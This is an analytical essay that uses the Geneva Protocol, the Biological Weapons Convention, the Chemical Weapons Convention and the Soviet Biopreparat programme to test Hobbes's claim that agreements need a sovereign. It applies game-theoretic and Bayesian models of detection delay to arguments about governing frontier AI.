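# The biological and chemical weapons bans as evidence about restraint without a world government

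## Hobbes's claim, the nuclear counterexample and the two weapons bans

Three treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids their use in war, though not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC) forbids chemical weapons outright. Almost every state has joined both conventions, but the record is mixed. The Soviet Union, a founding party to the BWC, ran a vast secret biological weapons programme in breach of it, and governments have repeatedly used chemical weapons in war since 1925.

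No world government enforces any of these treaties, so they are evidence in an old dispute. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that promises between parties with no common master do not hold, because whoever keeps one first is at the other's mercy. His solution was a sovereign, a power above all the parties that can force them to keep their agreements. The dispute has returned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some conclude that if such a technology could let a single actor do catastrophic harm, something close to a world sovereign has to control it. Others reply that states have held back from using nuclear weapons since 1945 with no sovereign over them. The chemical and biological weapons bans are a harder test of that reply.

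### Why the first to keep a promise is exposed

*Leviathan* came out in the last year of the English civil wars, and its argument starts from what life would be like without government. Hobbes thought people are roughly equal in that the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by ganging up. Two people who want the same thing become enemies. Each knows the other may strike, so the safest course is to strike first. People need not be wicked for this to happen, because even someone who would happily live within modest bounds has to attack in case a neighbour is not so easily satisfied. The outcome is a war of everyone against everyone, by which Hobbes meant a standing readiness to fight rather than constant battle.

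Everybody in that condition would be better off under an agreement to stop, but it is hard to make one that holds. If two enemies agree to disarm, the one who goes first is left unarmed, with only the other's word that he will follow. Hobbes held that such an agreement is void on any reasonable suspicion, because nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. He wrote in chapter 17 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In his view, agreements hold only when a common power can threaten a punishment greater than whatever the cheat expects to gain.

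In Hobbes's argument, even a party that sincerely wants to keep the agreement, and believes the other side probably does too, has a reason not to go first. In chapter 15 he says that the rules of peace always bind a person to want them kept, but bind him to follow them only when he has enough security that others will too.

A passage in the same chapter complicates Hobbes's claim, and it bears on treaties more than the famous line does. He imagines a "fool" who asks why he should keep a promise when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes replies that, even without a sovereign, the fool should keep it if the other side has already done its part. Nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs allies, and a man who openly breaks his promises will find allies only if they misjudge him, which he cannot sensibly count on. So even *Leviathan* contains a reason to keep promises that comes from the other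 parties rather than from a sovereign. The reason is weak, because it fails if the breach stays secret or if the cheat grows strong enough to do without allies.

### Hedley Bull and order among states

Hobbes also saw that his argument fits governments less well than it fits people. Kings, he wrote in chapter 13, live in "the posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed at each other, forts on their frontiers and spies in each other's kingdoms. But their subjects can still farm and trade behind those forts, he argued, so the rivalry of sovereigns does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without a government. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* goes further and calls it a mistake to think he drew a strict parallel between persons and states.

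Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, built on that remark in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that states can have order without a government over them, because they share an interest in limiting violence, keeping promises and leaving each other's possessions alone, and because diplomacy, international law and the balance of power help them act on it. He also argued that states are less vulnerable than a person, who has to sleep and can be killed by one blow. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, a law journal article, agrees and adds that states can find out much more than individuals can about what their rivals are planning, which weakens the fear that drives people to strike first.

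This defence of life without a sovereign depends heavily on states being hard to destroy. Bull knew this, and accepted that nuclear weapons had made it reasonable to ask whether violence now threatens a state as it has always threatened a person. The same doubt applies to any technology that could ruin a country all at once.

### Bostrom's case for concentrated control

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the clearest modern version of the case for a sovereign. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or as world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

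He calls present arrangements the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group inside their borders from breaking the law. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, human motives vary widely, so many actors follow their own interest and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

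Different technologies would break this arrangement in different ways. If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, somebody would, and Bostrom sees better policing as the only remedy. In another scenario, "safe first strike", only governments hold the weapon, but whichever used it first would be nearly unharmed. Ordinary leaders would then have a strong reason to attack, and domestic policing would not stop them. Bostrom names AI, advanced biological weapons and swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might create such a situation. He also describes a race to build machine superintelligence that puts the leading developer in the position of the man deciding whether to disarm first, because the developer must either launch its system before it is safe or give up its lead to somebody more reckless.

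The remedy for dangers of this sort is global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement even when they have strong incentives to defect, with inspections as intrusive as necessary. Bostrom notes that, as far as this argument goes, a superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, without a world government set up by consent.

He treats the hypothesis as an open question and attaches many cautions to it. A bad ideology could take control of a world government and keep it permanently, and he does not judge whether the gain in safety would be worth that risk. He claims only that in a range of scenarios nothing short of such power would be enough, and that a crisis may leave no time to build it.

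### The nuclear record

The usual answer is that the world has already faced this problem once, with nuclear weapons. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons for the time being, while all other members promised to go without and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea now have the bomb too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates that the nine states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, compared with a Cold War peak of some 70,000.

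Bostrom reads the same history as a failure. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and scrapping most of the weapons would have reduced it and saved a great deal of money, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Scholars also disagree about how much of the outcome was luck.

Even taken at face value, the nuclear record is an odd counterexample to Hobbes. The nuclear powers have refrained from using their weapons but have kept them pointed at one another, much like the gladiators he describes. The states that promised to go without nuclear weapons are better evidence of restraint, but they did so under inspection, and several are protected by an ally's arsenal. A cleaner test would be a weapon that all states, including the great powers, have agreed to give up.

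### What the three treaties require

That is what the BWC and the CWC ask for. The table sets out their terms beside those of the older Protocol.

| | Geneva Protocol (1925) | BWC (1972) | CWC (1993) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bans** | Use of chemical and biological weapons in war | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons |
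| **In force since** | 1928 | 1975 | 1997 |
| **Parties** | Nearly 150 | 190 | 193 |
| **Who inspects** | Nobody under the treaty; the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use | Nobody | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| **Who decides on a breach** | The treaty names no one | The UN Security Council, on a party's complaint | The OPCW's member states, who can pass grave cases to the UN |

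The figures for the two conventions come from SIPRI and are for the end of 2025. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members that are not parties to the CWC.

The Protocol is weaker than its wording suggests because many governments joined with a reservation that let them answer a chemical or germ attack in kind. For them it was a promise not to use these weapons first, and they could lawfully keep a stockpile for retaliation. The BWC ended that right for germ weapons and the CWC for chemical ones, and both require members to destroy what they have. Vaccine makers need dangerous microbes and industry needs toxic chemicals, so neither convention could simply outlaw the materials. Both instead base legality on purpose, so a state may not hold as a weapon a substance that hospitals or factories may legally use.

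The two bans differ in verification, the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. The OPCW, based in The Hague, carries out routine inspections, investigates alleged attacks and can inspect a suspect site at another member's request. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, describes how the member states elect a 41-seat Executive Council to run the OPCW. The council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, and no single country can veto its decisions. The BWC has no comparable system, and its members instead consult one another and exchange information voluntarily.

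Diplomats have tried to change this, but talks on a binding protocol to strengthen the BWC collapsed in 2001. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose agenda includes compliance and verification, but it too operates by consensus, so any delegation can hold up the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly supported the draft in August 2026, while Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions and the United States had raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counted five negotiating days left after that session. They fall on 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027.

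### Where a complaint ends

Inspectors can establish that a state has breached a treaty, but they cannot make it stop. The OPCW's members can suspend a violator's rights within the organisation and recommend penalties, but the organisation has no troops and cannot order sanctions. The CWC lets them refer grave cases to the UN General Assembly, which can only recommend action, and to the Security Council. A BWC member that suspects another of a breach can also take its evidence to the Security Council, and the other members have promised to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Nuclear cases go to the Council as well, since the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues point out, can only report what it finds.

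The Security Council is the nearest thing to a sovereign in this system, because it alone can impose sanctions on all states or authorise force. A substantive decision needs nine votes from its fifteen members, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto it. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement, so any of the five can lawfully block action against itself or a friend. One of Hobbes's laws of nature was that nobody is a fit judge in his own cause. The Council also has no army of its own, so it depends on national governments to carry out its decisions.

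The five are also the states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. In practice, no higher authority enforces any of these agreements against them.

The lack of a sovereign is common to all three kinds of weapon, so it cannot by itself explain why one ban failed in secret, the other failed in the open, and nuclear weapons stayed unused. Something else must account for the difference, and AI might share it with one of these weapons but not the others.

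How far the two bans weaken the nuclear counterexample depends partly on what it is supposed to prove. If the claim is that states keep dangerous promises when no one can force them to, the Soviet programme alone seriously weakens it. If the claim is only that the world can avoid the worst without a sovereign, the effect is harder to judge. CBW Events concedes that the BWC has neither an institution nor formal verification, but still counts it a success that germ weapons never spread as widely as many had feared.

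## What a promise needs to hold without an enforcer, and what an unbroken record proves

Hobbes's answer to the fool, that promise-breakers run out of allies, works only if the allies find out before the gains from the breach outweigh the loss of their support. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, gives a way to calculate how soon they must find out.

Suppose two states have each promised to give up a weapon, and every year each either complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets a payoff R. If both cheat, each gets a lower payoff, P. If only one cheats, it gets T, the highest payoff, and the other gets S, the lowest. If they faced this choice only once, each would do better by cheating whatever the other did, so both would cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

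Cheating can be less attractive when the parties expect to deal with each other again. The political scientist Kenneth Oye writes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that a potential cheat weighs the immediate gain against the cooperation it stands to lose later. He notes that in laboratory experiments people cooperate substantially more when they expect to play again. His argument draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who held that answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating makes a player's future benefits depend on its present conduct. The players punish each other's cheating themselves, without a sovereign.

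### How late is too late

Governments care less about the future than about the present. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one. With δ = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth 90 per cent of the same benefit now, and a benefit in two years is worth 81 per cent. A state that complies for ever, with a partner that does the same, can then expect a total of

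$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

Now suppose the state cheats and its partner discovers this only after k years. The cheat collects T in each of those years. Then the partner gives up on the agreement for good, and both get P every year from then on. The cheat's total is

$$\frac{T(1-\delta^k)}{1-\delta} + \frac{\delta^k P}{1-\delta}$$

where the first part covers the k years of undiscovered cheating and the second part everything afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns that into

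$$R \ge T - \delta^k (T-P)$$

and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The left side is how much a punishment that starts k years from now counts today. The right side is what the cheat gains each year by cheating (T − R), divided by what it loses each year once its partner responds (T − P).

With the usual textbook payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 when cheating goes undiscovered for six years, so restraint holds. The left-hand side falls to 0.48 at seven years and 0.21 at fifteen, so restraint fails. The total payoff from complying is 30, while the payoff from cheating is 28.7 if discovery takes six years and 41.8 if it takes fifteen. For restraint to hold when discovery takes fifteen years, a government would have to give next year more than 95 per cent of the weight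 it gives this year.

The payoffs are invented, so six years is not an estimate for any real treaty. But in real treaties too, each further year of delay reduces the weight of a punishment by a constant proportion, and the Soviet germ-weapons organisation Biopreparat stayed largely secret for about fifteen years.

Other versions of the game give similar results. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, studies players who learn their best strategy against each other, and finds the same threshold when punishment comes two rounds late. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025), pairs play the game at many locations, and news of cheating has to travel between them over a network. The longer the news can take to arrive, the fewer games are left in which to punish the cheat. Cooperation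 becomes harder or even impossible as the delay approaches the total number of games.

### Four conditions for restraint

The inequality depends on how long it takes to detect cheating, how others respond, how much the cheater gains, and what the cheater loses even if nobody ever catches it.

The detection delay, k, is the time between the start of a violation and the point when others know enough about it to respond. A suspicion that governments cannot act on does not end the delay. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) applies the same test to training runs. He argues that if monitors find a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

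The response to a violation matters as much as its discovery. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection is unlikely to deter a violator unless the violator also fears consequences that outweigh the gain. He considered four such consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it. The punishment in the model is restoration, since both sides arm and each gets what it would have had with no treaty. If the injured country does less, the cheat keeps more than P. If the cheat is left with 2.5 a year instead of 1, for example, restraint survives a delay of only two years.

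The injured country might also do nothing. If it responds with probability q, and otherwise leaves the cheat to collect T for ever, the condition becomes

$$q\,\delta^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

In the original example, cheating is worth trying even if it is discovered within a year, unless the chance of a response is at least 56 per cent. Perfect inspections would therefore not deter cheating if governments were unlikely to act on the findings.

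A larger gain from cheating has the same effect as a weaker response. If T rises from 5 to 10, the longest delay at which restraint still holds falls from six years to two, and if T is above 21, restraint fails even with a one-year delay. A treaty that has held for a weapon of modest value is therefore weak evidence that one would hold for a weapon that offers a decisive advantage.

The remaining condition does not depend on detection. A secret weapons programme costs money and may injure its own workers, and a government may think it wrong. Suppose these drawbacks reduce the cheat's payoff from T to T − c in every year of secret cheating. With c = 1, restraint survives a delay of ten years instead of six. With c = 2, cheating yields no more than complying, so restraint holds however long the secret lasts.

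Oye uses "Harmony" to describe a situation in which nobody gains by cheating. He warns scholars to suspect Harmony whenever they see states cooperating, and to rule it out before asking how the states overcame temptation. States that never wanted a weapon can keep a perfect record even under a treaty that could not have restrained them if they had wanted it.

### What the model leaves out

Two states can punish each other without hurting anyone else, but the BWC and the CWC each have about 190 parties. A state that answers another's secret germ programme by starting its own also breaks its promise to all the rest. Oye points out that in a large group such retaliation can spread cheating instead of containing it. A larger group is also more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, or one too weak to detect a breach or respond to it. His remedy is an institution through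 which members can punish the violator alone, though they first have to cooperate to create it.

The model also assumes that everybody can recognise cheating and that a government can carry out its threats. But Oye argues that parties may disagree about what counts as a breach, and that officials or arms suppliers may resist the policy changes that reciprocity requires. The punishment in the model is also so harsh that one false alarm would end the agreement for good. A more forgiving response avoids that, but it deters real cheating less.

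The calculation's most serious omission for the dispute about a world sovereign is a gain large enough to end the game. The calculation assumes that after k years the injured state can still push the cheat down to P. A successful surprise attack might leave nobody able to do that, so Oye treats such an attack as much like a game played once. Bostrom's "safe first strike" is an extreme case. Daley raises a similar doubt about AI, where a state that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring that might end that lead.

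Governments can sometimes change their incentives before they decide whether to cooperate. Oye suggests dividing a big disarmament step into many small ones, so that whoever moves first risks less at each stage. He also suggests making a continuing relationship, such as trade, depend on resisting a one-off temptation to cheat. Both methods ease Hobbes's problem of who disarms first, and neither needs a sovereign. They help less with a secret programme, since a partner that does not know of a breach has no reason to stop the next step or cut off trade.

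### What silence shows

The game is about whether a state will want to cheat. A treaty record with no known violations leaves open whether any state did, since either all the members complied or some cheated and nobody noticed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much the lack of known violations should count as evidence of compliance.

Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that a state is complying, and let d be the probability that others would have seen a violation if there had been one. A complying state produces silence every time, leaving false alarms aside for now. A cheating state produces it with probability 1 − d. Having seen nothing, an observer should therefore put the probability of compliance at

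$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

If 100 of 200 states comply and 100 cheat, p is 0.5. If observers catch 95 per cent of the cheats, five escape, and 100 of the 105 clean records are genuine, or 95 per cent. If observers catch 20 per cent, 80 cheats escape, and 100 of the 180 clean records are genuine, or 56 per cent. A clean record under weak detection should therefore barely change anyone's confidence that a state complies. With 20 per cent detection, someone who was 90 per cent confident beforehand would rise only to 92 per cent, so nearly all of that confidence would come from their prior belief.

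A long record without a detected violation can be weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. If observers had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme each year, fifteen years without a detection would raise their confidence in compliance from 50 to 97 per cent. But the chances are not independent, because a programme that is well hidden this year will probably be well hidden next year for the same reasons. If half of all secret programmes were impossible to find, no number of years without a detection could raise that confidence above 67 per cent.

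Inspections can also produce false alarms. Suppose 95 per cent of states comply, and inspectors catch 95 per cent of cheats but also wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the innocent. An accusation is then as likely to be false as true, because innocent states so outnumber guilty ones. Across 190 members, there would be about nine false accusations in every round of inspections. This does not mean that a treaty should rely only on unmistakable evidence. At a time when American officials wanted clear-cut evidence of Soviet compliance, O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, used a simple model to argue that a system can give more ambiguous evidence and still be better at both deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. A sensitive system may well produce more doubtful cases than a crude one because it picks up faint traces that the crude one would miss.

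For the use of a nuclear weapon in war, d is practically 1. Nobody could miss the destruction of a city, so the absence of known nuclear attacks since 1945 means there have been none. Other nuclear activities can be harder to detect. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban while the United States was asking for seven, partly because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. A secret laboratory is even harder to detect, because it may produce no seismic signal and look the same as a legal one.

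Even a record that everyone can see may prove less about the future than it seems to. If the risk of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without it would still have been 44 per cent. At a risk of 3.6 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 5 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that nuclear war was likely in any given year, but it is not enough to tell whether the arrangement is safe or carries a serious danger each decade.

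### Use, stockpiling, development and spread

"Restraint" can mean that states don't use a weapon, don't stockpile it or don't develop it at all, or that it doesn't spread to more states and armed groups. The chance of detecting a breach differs among these four, and restraint on the same weapon can be strong in one sense and weak in another. The scores below are broad judgements.

| Restraint on | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Chance of seeing a breach |
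|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Good: none in war since 1945 | Good: no confirmed large-scale use in war since 1945 | Poor: repeated use in war | High, though a germ attack might pass for a natural outbreak |
| **Stockpiling** | Poor: nine states keep arsenals | Poor in the Soviet case, uncertain today | Fairly good: members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but not every stock was declared | Moderate for large stores, low for small ones |
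| **Development** | Poor: the nine are still improving their weapons | Worst: a founding party ran a vast secret programme | Mixed: most members stopped, but Syria hid part of its programme | Low, especially for germ laboratories |
| **Spread** | Fairly good: nine states | Apparently good | Mixed: few states, but armed groups have made them too | Moderate for nuclear weapons, lower for the others |

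The biological ban failed where violations are hardest to see and has a good record where they are easier to see. The repeated game roughly predicts this, because a long delay in detection protects a secret developer much better than it protects an army that uses disease against its enemies. But the apparently good score for spread in the same table should be read with caution, because a small programme could escape notice more easily than the huge Soviet one did.

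The chemical bans have had the opposite problem. Members have destroyed enormous declared stocks under inspection, yet governments have gone on using chemical weapons in war. These attacks leave victims and often witnesses, so a detection delay of many years cannot explain them. Under the model, the likelier explanations are a weak response, a large battlefield gain, or attackers who cared little about the future.

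The nuclear powers have a good record of not using their weapons but a poor record of giving them up. That distinction matters for any technology that is dangerous even before anyone uses it in war, such as a germ that could escape from the laboratory developing it.

### Three senses of "weaker evidence"

People who call the biological and chemical weapons bans weaker evidence for restraint than the nuclear record may mean any of three things, each with a different consequence.

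Known breaches may mean that the restraint failed. The Soviet programme violated the BWC, and chemical attacks have violated the bans on use. These cases count directly against the claim that states keep such promises when no sovereign compels them. The treaties may still have prevented other programmes or attacks, but the claim has to be weakened to account for the breaches.

Most countries today have no known germ weapons programme. The chance of detecting one is low, so this absence is only slight evidence of compliance, but it is not evidence of a hidden programme like the Soviet one either. An observer should judge mainly by other evidence, such as defectors' accounts or a country's openness to visitors.

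Or they may mean that states held back for some reason other than the ban, perhaps because germ weapons had little military value or because a taboo made them unthinkable with or without a treaty. CBW Events gives the BWC a major part of the credit for the weapons' failure to spread, but the record alone cannot establish that. Suppose an effective ban would have given a 95 per cent chance of no large-scale germ warfare since 1975, and that the chance would have been 90 per cent without one. Someone who began with even odds that the ban was effective should be only 51 per cent confident after seeing the record. If states did hold back for other reasons, the restraint would still be real, but there would be little reason to expect a similar treaty to hold for a weapon that generals badly wanted.

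Three kinds of weapon are also too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, especially when several conditions differ at once. The cases are not independent either, since the same great powers dominate all three histories and the Geneva Protocol covered both chemical and biological weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation may also have discouraged some chemical or biological attacks, in which case nuclear weapons explain part of the restraint. Comparisons within each ban are more informative, because the same treaty held for some members and failed for others.

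## The Soviet germ-weapons programme hidden under the treaty

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositaries, the states that look after its official documents, along with the United States and Britain. Russia has since taken its place. The Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty on the day it came into force. It had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a short history submitted to the US Congress, dates the decisive step to the end of 1971, when the Communist Party's Central Committee, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved a massive expansion of the programme. The Soviet government signed the treaty in April 1972.

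In November 1969 the United States unexpectedly announced the end of its offensive germ-weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also given up germ weapons, proposed a treaty with on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated a text without them, so when the convention took effect in March 1975, each had little more than the other's word that it would comply. In Hobbes's terms, the United States disarmed first and the Soviet Union did not follow. The United States came to no harm, but it still had nuclear weapons, so its risk was much smaller than the one Hobbes had in mind.

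### A weapons programme inside a medical industry

Biopreparat, the organisation that provided most of the cover, dates from 1973. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected Soviet sites, describes it as a "civilian" front for the research, development and production of weapons. Kelly (2002) explains in *The Trilateral Agreement* that on paper it belonged to the Soviet medical bureaucracy. Its institutes and factories also made real vaccines and medicines, which gave it a true explanation for employing so many microbiologists. The secret work needed much the same buildings and skills as the open work. Its secret task, code-named Ferment, was to apply genetic engineering to germ weapons, according to CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland.

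The Ministry of Defence kept its own institutes separate from Biopreparat. Kelly describes Biopreparat as a peripheral part of the programme that provided respectability and expertise and passed new techniques on to the military. A foreign spy who discovered Biopreparat's real purpose would still not have seen the most important laboratories.

Secrecy also limited what people inside the programme knew. Kelly recalls that a defector who had run a Biopreparat institute knew less about the whole organisation than another who had been one of its deputy directors. Even the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the party, discussed the programme under the heading "Special Problems", and Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to the Politburo.

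Each site also had a *legenda*, a cover story that gave its buildings and equipment an innocent purpose. When foreigners eventually arrived, officials told them test chambers were for agricultural projects and closed some rooms on the pretext of quarantine.

In addition to its stockpiles, the Soviet Union kept factories on standby. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight that were ready to begin mass production within a year of an order, in anticipation of a major war with the United States. A standby factory is easier to explain away than a large stockpile because it can pass for an ordinary factory with spare capacity.

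Leitenberg estimates that the Soviet programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, along with a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, gives a total of 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director who defected, put it at about 60,000. These totals include many people who never worked on a weapon and may not have known of any. Even so, the programme's size makes it hard to argue that a large secret programme must soon leak.

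### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Central Committee papers that historians have obtained date from 1986 to 1992, so historians have had to infer the motives for the decision of 1971.

Soviet leaders may have thought the Americans were cheating too, and American agencies had tried to make them think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After the announcement of November 1969, they had a double agent tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

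The timing fits, since the Soviet decision came only months later. Leitenberg's history with Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two judgements are compatible if the false reports changed what the programme worked on but not whether it went ahead.

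Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American weapons site between 1971 and 1992. Soviet officials, who were hiding dozens of weapons laboratories of their own, knew how little an unsuccessful search proves, though it might have reassured a government that was open to persuasion. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to demonstrate its innocence.

The programme's managers had their own reasons to keep it going. Leitenberg identifies them as a small group of senior figures in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) concludes that the government spent billions of roubles on research that added nothing to the country's security. If so, the gain from cheating (T in the repeated game) went mainly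 to the people who ran the programme, while the whole country paid for the work. So even if a treaty makes breaking it unprofitable for a state, a weapons institute may still gain from cheating.

Soviet leaders also had little reason to expect a penalty, because they had a veto in the Security Council. But they must have expected exposure to do them some harm, or they would not have taken so much trouble to prevent it. Mikhail Gorbachev was still denying the programme to Western leaders in 1991.

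### Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak nearly exposed the deception in its fifth year. In April and May 1979, people died of the disease in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million some 1,400 km east of Moscow. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals and does not normally pass from person to person. When reports reached the Western press in early 1980, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American agencies blamed an accidental release from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

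Once the press reports appeared, US intelligence analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. Nobody had seen the significance of this material when it was collected.

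The tainted-meat story was plausible because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and livestock south of the city had died of it that spring. City officials had put up posters about uninspected meat and burned meat at road checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented the story in the United States. They described 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, and attributed 79 to eating bad meat and 17 to skin contact.

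Some eminent Western scientists found this credible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been pressing Moscow to let in independent investigators, heard the doctors' account with three colleagues. They later wrote, in the paper that disproved the story, that they had found the Soviet case plausible but wanted more evidence.

Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the outbreak from other sources because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. They had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, and they checked it against gravestones, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviews with relatives and survivors. They counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

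Next they mapped where each patient had probably spent the daytime in the first week of April, using the 66 of the 77 whose home and workplace they knew. Fifty-seven fell within a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

Five patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city helped to fix the date. Their army reserve classes at a base inside the strip began on Monday 2 April, so they had probably not been exposed before then. Records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along the strip for most of that Monday and hardly ever did so again that month. The first people fell ill two days later. Animals had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 km away.

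Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the wind. The team concluded that the anthrax had escaped from the military facility during the day on 2 April. It did not determine what the military had been doing there or what had gone wrong. Alibekov later told PBS Frontline, the American documentary series, that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Officials at the facility said in the early 1990s that they had been working on a vaccine and knew of no escape.

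The BWC permits vaccine research, and the map could not show what the anthrax was for, so the accident alone never proved a violation. Although it killed at least 66 people in a large city, outsiders argued about its cause for more than a decade. Kelly writes that Sverdlovsk alerted Western governments to a possible weapons programme but led to no concerted response.

### What the defectors changed

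By the mid-1980s Britain and the United States had considerable intelligence on the Soviet programme, and the United States had publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaching the treaty in January 1984. In Kelly's account, it still took a defector to make leaders act. In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what his institute had been doing. The following spring the British and American governments jointly told the Soviet Union to end the programme.

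The accusation came nine years after the treaty took effect, and evidence strong enough to act on took another six. Under the detection-delay condition, the second interval is more worrying, because the Soviet Union's rivals largely knew about the programme in those years but could do little with the knowledge.

Confronting the Soviet leadership did not end the programme either. By Leitenberg's count, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about it the whole time. As early as November 1986, Soviet leaders had discussed destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else, which would have removed the most incriminating evidence and preserved the ability to make more. By 1991 Gorbachev was also losing control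 of the country and depended on hard-liners, which Leitenberg suggests partly explains why the programme continued.

Gorbachev did offer a visit. A joint team went to four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991, after long negotiations that had given the hosts time to clean up. At one institute, junior staff admitted to research on smallpox, and their superiors promptly contradicted them. A Soviet team visited the United States that December and saw the derelict remains of the programme that had ended in 1969, but claimed to have found a mothballed capability. Alibekov, a member of that team, defected the following year and confirmed that the Soviet side had used deception before and during the visits to its institutes.

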